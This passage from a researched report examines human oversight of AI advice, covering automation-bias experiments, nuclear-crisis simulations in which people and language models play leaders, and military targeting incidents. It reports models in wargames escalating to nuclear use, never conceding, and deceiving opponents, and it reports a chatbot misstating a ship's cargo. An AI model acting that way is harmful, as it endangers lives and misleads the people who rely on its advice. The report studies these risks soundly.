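*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received a second opinion and could change their answer. They were told that this opinion came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The advice was in fact right or wrong at random.

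People who knew least about AI changed their answer after about 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. People who had done well in practice rounds also changed their answers less often.

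A lower rate of switching is not necessarily better, because half of the advice was correct. Someone who ignored all of it would avoid automation bias but also miss every justified warning. Accuracy is a more informative measure. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share who used the AI's advice correctly rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. That suggests knowledge of AI can improve judgment about when to trust it, although people with such knowledge may differ from others in many ways. The sample also included few real experts, as only 25 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

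In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Young public | West Point cadets |
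|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, when its advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make an error by following the AI. The paper's headline figures of 9.0% and 3.9% understate how often this happened because they include trials in which the AI was right and this error was impossible. The adjusted estimates in the third row exclude those trials.

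Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The counts make this doubtful. The cadets had 516 trials with AI advice, of which about 258 should have had correct advice, and they kept their first answer in 229. Cadets who identified 77% of aircraft in practice were probably right at first in most of those trials, so they had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI. The true rate of aversion is probably much lower than 44%.

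The paper also describes the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion in which the Aegis system identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected this. But Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and the crew overlooked or misread its data rather than rejecting it.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did better because of their training, which includes the responsible use of AI, but say they cannot prove it. The two surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT appeared in between. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and West Point selects its students. The cadets were also more skilled at the task, but in a statistical model covering both groups, only being at West Point predicted whether someone would follow wrong advice, while practice scores and background in AI did not. That leaves general military training, motivation and selection as possible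 causes, along with AI courses.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the young public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. The cadets' response may reflect good training, and it is sensible if the description is honest. In the experiment, however, advisers described as well tested were wrong as often as the others, so cadets who relied on the description gained nothing.

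Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had its clearest effect on those who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues urge caution about comparing these groups, whose confidence intervals sometimes overlap. Still, the pattern suggests that familiarity with technology should not be treated as a form of training. An organisation that chose its most enthusiastic AI users as reviewers might be choosing the people least likely to correct the AI.

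### When a person and an AI do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners, although many supporters of human oversight assume that the pair will outperform both. The shortfall was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). It came mainly from decision tasks, while pairs did relatively better at creating things such as text and images.

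People working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another on classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI has made a mistake. On this evidence, human review becomes less useful as AI improves, unless the reviewers have information that the AI lacks.

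But the meta-analysis does not show that a human veto over a better AI is a mistake. In most of these experiments an AI advised and a person decided, so the person could turn the AI's correct refusal into an approval, which someone with only a veto cannot do. Most measures of accuracy also count all errors equally. In the earlier example of 10,000 proposed acts, adding the 60% reviewer cut the disasters from 5 to 2 but raised total errors from 5 to 497, so an accuracy score would rate the pair far below the AI alone. The experiments are strong evidence against human review where both kinds of error are about equally harmful, as in sorting hotel reviews, but weak evidence where one kind is catastrophic.

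### Rare errors, high stakes and newer systems

Experimenters need many errors to study, so they make the machine wrong far more often than a real one would be. The AI in the aircraft experiments was wrong half the time, and the grade the Greek teachers saw was always wrong. People are worse at finding things they rarely encounter. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

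Accurate machines also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved a thousand correct recommendations from an AI will probably catch fewer of its errors than these experiments suggest. Many of the experiments also consist of repeated short trials, so participants can learn how good the machine is, which someone who faces a decision once in a career cannot do.

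No ethical experiment can fully reproduce the stakes of an irreversible decision. A participant risks at most a small payment, while an officer who might start a war would surely try harder and might judge better as a result. But effort does not guarantee accuracy, and high stakes can also add fear and haste, as they did on the Vincennes. New York judges who decide whether to jail defendants before trial know that a mistake can put someone in jail needlessly or lead to a violent crime. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues nevertheless estimated in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) that an algorithm could have prevented up to 25% of crime by defendants awaiting trial without jailing more people.

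Most of the machines in these experiments were also far simpler than the AI of late 2026. The aid in the 1999 flight simulation displayed short messages, and the Commission's models graded each characteristic of an applicant. Neither could answer a reviewer's questions or argue for its recommendation. A current language model can do both, which may help a reviewer find a flaw or may persuade the reviewer to drop a correct objection. As Kahn and colleagues note, AI errors are now often plausible but false statements, and these are harder to notice than a recommendation that the gauges plainly contradict.

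## People and language models in simulated nuclear crises

Simulated crises are closer to real decisions about using nuclear weapons than earlier tasks such as sorting aircraft or grading schoolwork. A person or a language model plays a leader, hears about a war or an incoming attack, and chooses what to do. Researchers can measure how readily players use nuclear weapons, and whether their choices change with details that should not matter, such as which option they saw first. Unlike in most of the experiments described so far, nobody can say for certain which choice is right, so researchers can't count errors or measure a catch rate.

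### People in the role of president

The Nuclear Biscuit is a virtual reality simulation by Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University in Washington, and Moritz Kütt of IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. "Biscuit" is the nickname of the card that holds an American president's launch codes. The participant plays the president and learns that early-warning systems have detected nuclear missiles heading for the United States. The participant has 15 minutes to respond, and waiting may mean losing the country's land-based missiles. The participant can choose among three retaliatory strikes, which would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*. The simulation ends when an aide displays the launch codes, without showing what happens next.

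Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Most participants launched, but reports differ on how many. Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, gives the share as two-thirds, based on an interview with Weiner. Another reported figure is 90% of 79 participants, which is closer to Kütt's remark during the study that "only very few decided not to respond", quoted in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*. The project consisted of one experiment and two sets of controlled observations, so the two figures may describe different groups. Transcripts of the sessions are in a public archive as *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025), but the catalogue entry gives no total, so the exact share remains uncertain.

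Even two-thirds is a high share to launch on a warning that may be false. Participants had heard that the information was uncertain, and a president who waits can still retaliate later with submarine missiles. But launching wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the simulation doesn't establish whether the attack was real, and some strategists believe that a president should fire the land-based missiles before losing them. The participants also had a harder job than Petrov in one respect, because he knew why the satellites might be wrong, while they had to rely on other people's assessment of a system they did not know.

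Riles reports Weiner's explanation that people in a crisis fall back on learned language and institutional habits, so they try to protect military assets when they should be thinking about human survival. Weiner also said that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. A real president would know more about nuclear weapons than a student, but would face the same deadline and shortage of information.

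An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Requiring a second leader to agree would be a weak safeguard if nearly everyone in that position would launch. If two leaders each had a 90% chance of launching and decided independently, both would choose to launch 81% of the time. If each had a two-thirds chance, both would do so 44% of the time (2/3 × 2/3). The real protection would probably be smaller, because both would hear the same briefing and choose from the same list of options.

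### How the list of options changes the choice

A president can always decide not to launch, but advisers may not mention that option. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a separate survey experiment in which Weiner tested whether leaving it out affects the decision. Some people chose only among nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while others also had an explicit option not to launch. More people declined to launch when that option was listed. The extra refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner infers that these people wanted to refuse all along but, under pressure, did not think to ask for an unlisted option.

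Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, describe the same pattern, in which many people choose not to launch when that option is listed, but most retaliate when it is not. Neither account gives percentages, and the full paper was still an unpublished manuscript in early 2026, so the size of the effect is unclear. If it is large, the high share of launches in the Nuclear Biscuit may partly result from the options its advisers offered. The formal power to refuse would also be a weaker safeguard than it seems, since people may not use it unless someone reminds them of it.

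The psychologist Paul Slovic has studied such effects in larger surveys. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, asked 2,957 American adults to read about an invented war in which Iran has attacked the United States. The scenario comes from a 2017 study by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino. The United States expects to win a ground war but will lose soldiers, and a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end the war quickly and save them. Half the respondents could choose a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other half one that would kill 2 million. The number of soldiers at risk also varied.

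In about 70% of all answers, respondents preferred to continue the ground war. Support for a nuclear strike depended heavily on predicted American losses. When the article gave no number of soldiers at risk, about 14% preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 people. Support rose to 50% when the article predicted 40,000 American deaths. For the strike that would kill 2 million, it rose from about 15% to 36%. Even with only 100 soldiers at risk, more than a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear strike.

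Slovic and colleagues attribute part of this to *psychic numbing*, the tendency for people's feelings about deaths to grow much more slowly than the number of deaths. Across all versions in which the strike would save every soldier at risk, 31.6% of respondents supported killing 100,000 civilians and 27.6% supported killing 2 million, a small difference for twenty times as many deaths. Respondents were similarly inconsistent about American lives. They were less willing to use a nuclear weapon to cut losses from 20,000 soldiers to 12,000 than from 8,000 to none, although both strikes would save 8,000 soldiers.

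Later in the survey, respondents learned of a revised plan and chose again, this time among the ground war and both strikes.

| | First choice: nuclear strike | Second choice: strike killing 100,000 | Second choice: strike killing 2 million | Second choice: either strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents first offered the strike killing 100,000 | 31.6% | 28.2% | 4.0% | 32.2% |
| Respondents first offered the strike killing 2 million | 27.6% | 34.9% | 5.1% | 40.0% |

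Everyone had the same three options the second time, but 40.0% of the people who had first considered killing 2 million chose a nuclear weapon, compared with 32.2% of those who had first considered killing 100,000. One person in the 2 million group called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain".

Some of the rise from 27.6% to 40.0% is rational. Someone can consistently believe that saving the soldiers justifies 100,000 deaths but not 2 million, and that person should refuse the larger strike and then accept the smaller one. Judging by the other group, about 32% of people would accept the smaller strike without having seen the larger one first. The remaining 8 percentage points or so appear to come from the order in which people saw the options.

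Scientific American describes this as the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes another look better, as when an overpriced medium popcorn makes the large one look cheap. But the data show almost no such effect in overall support for nuclear use. When respondents who had considered the smaller strike also saw the larger one, total support rose only from 31.6% to 32.2%. The dangerous sequence, which a military briefing could easily follow, was to consider an extreme strike first and then be offered a milder one.

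Caring more about American soldiers than about Iranian civilians is a value, and survey results can't show that it is mistaken. The order effect is a better example of poor judgment, because the order of the three options shouldn't change a person's choice, whatever their values.

The answers also depended on who was choosing. Slovic and colleagues asked about eight attitudes that they regard as punitive, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. People who held at least five of the eight were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as those who held one or none. Republicans supported the strikes about twice as often as Democrats, but this difference nearly disappeared among equally punitive people. Among the most punitive, about 47% of each party's supporters chose the strike that would kill 100,000. Women supported the strikes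 more often than men when the article predicted a number of American deaths, and less often when it did not. Requiring a human to decide doesn't remove this variation, because the rule doesn't specify which human.

People also endorse restraint more readily as a principle than in a particular crisis. In a survey by the Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst, 83% of Americans said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area where civilians live. Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *To 'use or not to use' nuclear weapons?* that people think about nuclear decisions in complex ways, which suggests that correcting any single bias would not be enough.

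Leaders might judge better than online volunteers, but Post, Slovic and McDermott argue in *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* that expertise doesn't make leaders immune to poor judgment, because they have the same kind of brain as everyone else. In their military sample, 89% of respondents expected to feel high levels of anger after a serious enemy escalation, and 29% expected high levels of fear. Angry people tend to take more risks, and frightened people fewer. But the respondents were guessing at their own feelings, and an angry officer may still give careful advice.

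Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports a survey experiment with British parliamentarians and with American and British government employees. They were significantly more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a non-nuclear country when they believed the public supported it. So officials also respond to more than the military situation, although it is arguable whether they should ignore public opinion in a democracy.

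The historical record is more encouraging than the surveys. American leaders did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam despite losing tens of thousands of soldiers in each war. Slovic and colleagues attribute this restraint to memories of Hiroshima, which they worry are fading, as well as fear of escalation with the Soviet Union and China and concern for America's reputation. A survey respondent with a one-page article and a few minutes to answer has little reason to think about any of this, so the surveys may overstate how often a leader would choose a nuclear strike.

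### Language models as national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The crises included disputes over resources, tests of an alliance, fears of a first strike and threats to a regime's survival.

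Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words without numbers to show which were more severe. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

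At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, according to TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* and many other outlets. 3DTested reports that the models launched strategic strikes, the larger attacks on an enemy's homeland, only three times. Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo, the belief that using these weapons is unthinkable, did not restrain the models.

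The 95% figure is easy to misread. One headline, Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time*, makes it sound as if the models chose a nuclear strike in nearly every decision. But the figure counts games, and a game lasted about 16 turns on average, with a decision by each side in every turn. If each of those 32 decisions had only a 9% chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, about 95% of games would still include at least one:

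1 − (1 − 0.09)³² ≈ 0.95

The decisions were not independent, since one strike may provoke another, so the 9% figure is only an illustration. It shows that a model could refrain from nuclear use in most turns and still use a nuclear weapon in almost every game. Nuclear use in almost every game is a serious finding, because a real leader who uses a nuclear weapon even once in a long crisis has done something irreversible.

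Payne also found that the models never used any of the eight concessions among the available actions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Under acute pressure they sometimes reduced the level of violence but did not withdraw. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. According to Payne, the models showed little horror at the prospect of nuclear war, although their instructions included reminders of its effects.

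This result is hard to compare with Weiner's survey, in which people took the option not to launch once they could see it. Declining to launch is different from making a concession, and Payne's models could avoid nuclear weapons without conceding anything. No people played these games, so nobody knows whether they would have conceded more often. The games may also have encouraged toughness, because every one ended with a winner and a loser.

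Deadlines changed the models' behaviour a great deal. GPT-5.2 seemed passive in games without a time limit and won none of them. In games with a deadline, it won 75% and became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one. These percentages are imprecise because each model played only a dozen games, but the reversal suggests that an AI system that looks cautious in tests without a deadline might behave very differently when it has only minutes left to decide, as it would in a nuclear crisis.

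The models also deceived each other, for example by signalling peace while preparing an attack. The rules allowed this, and human leaders do it too. Their deception of each other is not evidence that a model would deceive the government it was advising.

### The same question asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is less realistic than a long game but provides much more data. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, and at the company Scale AI. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 are about how far to escalate in a crisis, and the rest are about building nuclear weapons, stopping other countries from building them, and arms control. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 questions by changing which country the leader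 represented and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They put each question to eight American and Chinese models five times, for about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, but in only 1.9% of its answers. It also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%.

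These percentages look much lower than Payne's 95%, mainly because they count single answers rather than whole games. If a player had a 1.9% chance of using a nuclear weapon in each decision, about 46% of games with 32 decisions would include at least one use. This explains much of the gap, but not all. The deadlines, the simulated accidents, an opponent who retaliates and different model versions could each explain some of the rest.

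The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions, and at least four matched on 67%. Some disagreement was inevitable, because the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that makes a model's answers vary at random. A developer could reduce it by changing that setting, but this would not improve the model's judgment, because the model would give the same answer every time even when the options were almost equally likely.

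Unlike Meehl's formulas, a language model used in this way may give different answers to the same facts. A president who asked it once would get a confident recommendation without knowing that asking again might have produced a different one. The obvious precaution is to ask several times and report how often the answers agree. Agreement still would not prove the answer right, because the model's training could lead it to make the same mistake each time.

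Framing also affected the models' answers. Three of the eight models gave a larger share of nuclear answers when the prompt said that the country's survival was at risk and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. Seven of the eight recommended nuclear options most often when the country was North Korea. That could be a stereotype, but Jensen and colleagues point out that it may be strategically appropriate to advise different countries differently. They also cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English, a difference that is harder to defend.

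### Comparing people with models

The best way to compare people with models is to give both the same task. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues did this by having national-security experts and language models separately play a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, behaved very differently depending on how the scenario was framed, and could not properly account for differences between opponents. Jensen and colleagues write more cautiously that models "can be more aggressive" than experts. They also note that the game had no nuclear options, so it provides little evidence about whether the models would have started a nuclear war. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models are several generations old.

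The newer studies of people and of models used different tasks, and either group can look safer depending on which studies are compared. Two-thirds of the people in the Nuclear Biscuit launched, while no model in the benchmark chose nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers. But nearly a third of Slovic's respondents chose a nuclear strike, while Payne's models used nuclear weapons in 95% of their games. In the Nuclear Biscuit, missiles were already on their way, and Slovic's respondents were winning a war against a country without nuclear weapons. The benchmark mixed many kinds of crisis, and Payne's models had to make dozens of decisions against an opponent that responded to their moves. These differences could easily matter more than whether the player was a person or a machine.

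The stakes were imaginary for both the people and the models. Someone in a virtual reality headset knows that nobody will die, and may launch out of curiosity or because the exercise seems to be about launching. A model may also recognise a test, or treat the scenario as the kind of story in which leaders make threats and carry them out. Real danger might make a person more careful or angrier, but it would not frighten a model, whose answers depend on the text it receives. A realistic simulation could therefore, in principle, test a model more faithfully than it tests a person.

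Evidence about models also goes out of date much faster than evidence about people. Developers have already replaced the models that Payne and Jensen's team tested, and the newer ones may be either more or less restrained. People change slowly, and the framing effects in Slovic's surveys resemble those that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in the 1970s. However, a government could test a new model on thousands of scenarios before using it and reject it if it did badly, which nobody can do with a president before an election.

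A government is more likely to use a language model as an adviser than to let it decide, and the model would probably help write the assessments and the list of options. The experiments on people suggest that whoever writes these has considerable influence. A model that described three strikes but left out waiting, or listed the most extreme strike first, could make a launch more likely while the president kept full authority. Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that the model's recommendations might also vary from one request to the next. The president's judgment would then not be an independent check on the model's, even if the president had no automation bias.

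Human advisers have the same influence, and Slovic and colleagues warn that they might manipulate a leader's decision unintentionally. Weiner's remedy, which works for both human and AI advisers, is to require every briefing to present the option not to launch as prominently as the strikes. Governments could fix this format in advance, so that neither an officer nor an AI system decides during a crisis whether to include that option.

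The findings about aggressive models are a strong reason not to let a language model start a nuclear attack, though no government has proposed this. They are a much weaker objection to letting a model veto a human launch order, since even an aggressive model could not add a launch that way. The models' inconsistency is a more serious problem for a veto, because a model that answers partly at random would block justified and unjustified launches at similar rates. Deciding whether an AI veto is worth having would take a different experiment. People and models would be given the same sensor readings and political reports, some from false alarms like those of 1979 and 1980 and some from simulated real attacks. Because the researchers would know which attacks were real, they could count wrongful launches and wrongful refusals for people, models and the two together.

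## Human approval in military targeting and in software agents

Armed forces and software companies already ask people to approve what machines recommend, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Unlike the decisions in the experiments and simulations, these have real consequences, and some of them kill people. The military evidence comes mostly from inquiries into disasters and from leaks, so it tells us more about how approval fails than about how often it fails. Counts of approvals and errors exist mainly for software agents.

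### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an air-defence system whose computers track and classify objects in the sky. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait just before midnight on 22 March. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. As the Tornado descended, its flight path met the battery's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because a power failure had disabled its equipment without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. According to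 the inquiry, the software might have reclassified the object if the crew had waited.

Patriot operators see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. This crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no data link to headquarters and no full picture of the air traffic. They also lacked the codes for a second type of query. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not cover false alarms. The inquiry did not find them at fault.

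The British defence ministry blamed "unique circumstances" (FlightGlobal, 2004). But on 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 (Riggs, *Blue On Blue*, 2004). This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that real targets had been rare. Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software had misclassified only 1 flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms, compared with nine real missiles. The designers had made the system largely automatic so that it could cope with heavy missile attacks, which did not come.

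The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control. That alone would probably not have saved the Tornado, since the same missing reply misled both the software and the crew. Waiting might have saved it, but would have been dangerous if the object had been a missile. The task force's other recommendations, better identification equipment and better sharing of data between air-defence systems, would have given operators a reason to disagree with the computer. Training exercises had already shown that the identification equipment performed poorly, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

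### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known account of rubber-stamp approval concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza to identify members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in the Israeli–Palestinian magazine +972 in April 2024, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The army had earlier checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 10% of them wrong.

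If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, although the army did not attack everyone listed. At 20 seconds each, approving all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, or five weeks for one officer working 40 hours a week. Spending longer on the same check would hardly have helped, because confirming that the target is a man catches an error only when the system has picked a woman. The reviewer would miss almost every case in which a man was listed because he shared a militant's name or had inherited a militant's phone.

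The Israeli military disputed the account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that its software is a tool analysts use to cross-reference intelligence. It also said that its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The military and the officers could both be partly right, because an army can require independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on each case. Outsiders have no approval records to check. Keating says only that overreliance on AI in Gaza may have led to civilian casualties.

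### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, at least one US missile struck a primary school in the southern city of Minab, according to the Associated Press (2026). O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, puts it at more than 170. The attackers hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets and weapons.

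The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. Satellite images taken years before the attack showed a playground, a separate entrance and walls between the school and the compound. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, cites officials who say that some intelligence analysts had noticed these changes. Nobody had entered them in the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also describes an overlooked note identifying the site as a school.

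The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November, so Maven's role in the error remains disputed. Officials familiar with the findings told Bloomberg that the causes included outdated intelligence, a lack of time and heavy reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets independently and that commanders make the decisions. The people who spoke to Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed humans rather than AI. David Petraeus, a retired general, has given his opinion that a person made the final decision.

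These accounts mostly conflict over whom to blame. People could have failed to update the database, Maven could have passed on the old entry, and a commander could then have approved the strike. What the reviewers saw and how long they had are still unknown. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old satellite photographs with new ones. The same database error could therefore have misled both Maven and the reviewers.

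The military could have made this mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, partly because target databases did not record that the embassy had moved. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) plausibly argues that AI's contribution at Minab was speed, which left fewer chances to verify bad intelligence before the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, said that humans make the final decisions but that AI cuts some work from hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Post (2026). But the old entry had been there long before the war, so analysts had years to correct it.

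Critics also cite Maven's accuracy at recognising objects, which was roughly 60% in Pentagon data published in 2024, against 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. These figures are too old to describe the system in 2026. They also measure object recognition, whereas the error at Minab, as far as anyone has reported, came from an outdated record.

*TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that the military and Palantir made to Maven after the strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also added more public information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. Most of these changes reverse the usual arrangement by using AI to check human records.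 Such a check could have caught the Minab error if it had compared the database entry with recent images or a public map. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so an analyst has to act on its flags.

### The Chinese ship

US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship during the same war, and the incident is a better case for human review, though not a simple one. CNN revealed it on 18 September 2026, citing four anonymous sources. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. Its answer combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this claim into a standard intelligence report.

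According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. After the operation had begun, officials examined the intelligence more closely, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped the operation.

People failed as a safeguard at least twice before they succeeded, first when the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer and again when commanders began an operation based on the report. Both errors fit the automation bias that experimenters have measured, although the commanders may not have known they were relying on a machine. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data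 came from.

The officials who caught the error had evidence and time that the Patriot crew lacked. They went back to the underlying intelligence instead of rereading the finished report, so they had evidence that the commanders apparently had not used. They had time because a boarding takes hours to prepare and a commander can call it off until the last moment.

Nobody has said publicly what prompted the closer look. If it was a routine check before any boarding, the safeguard worked as intended and would probably work again. It could also have been one official's hunch, or a chance remark by the analyst about using a chatbot. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying and that US Central Command did not immediately comment. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before,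 but did not say how many, or whether people had caught them in time.

### Refusals that nobody counts

None of the military cases includes the number of bad recommendations that people stopped. Suppose that 10 of the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran had been mistakes and that reviewers had removed nine of them. The reviewers would have caught 90% of the mistakes, and the public would know of one school. If there had been only one mistake and the reviewers had missed it, they would have caught none, but the public would still know of one school. Likewise, Patriot crews may have recognised many false tracks in 2003, but the published inquiries count only the aircraft that the crews hit.

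Secrecy makes this worse. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. By July 2026, the Trump administration had neither released the findings on Minab nor directly accepted blame, although an official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of a school. Reporters have therefore relied on anonymous sources, who may know only one part of the process and may prefer to blame another. For example, people who maintain a target database and people who work on the software have reason to emphasise each other's role.

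Armed forces could count these refusals internally. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards, rather than whether a human or a machine decides. Lewis said a military that doesn't check cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

### Software agents that ask permission

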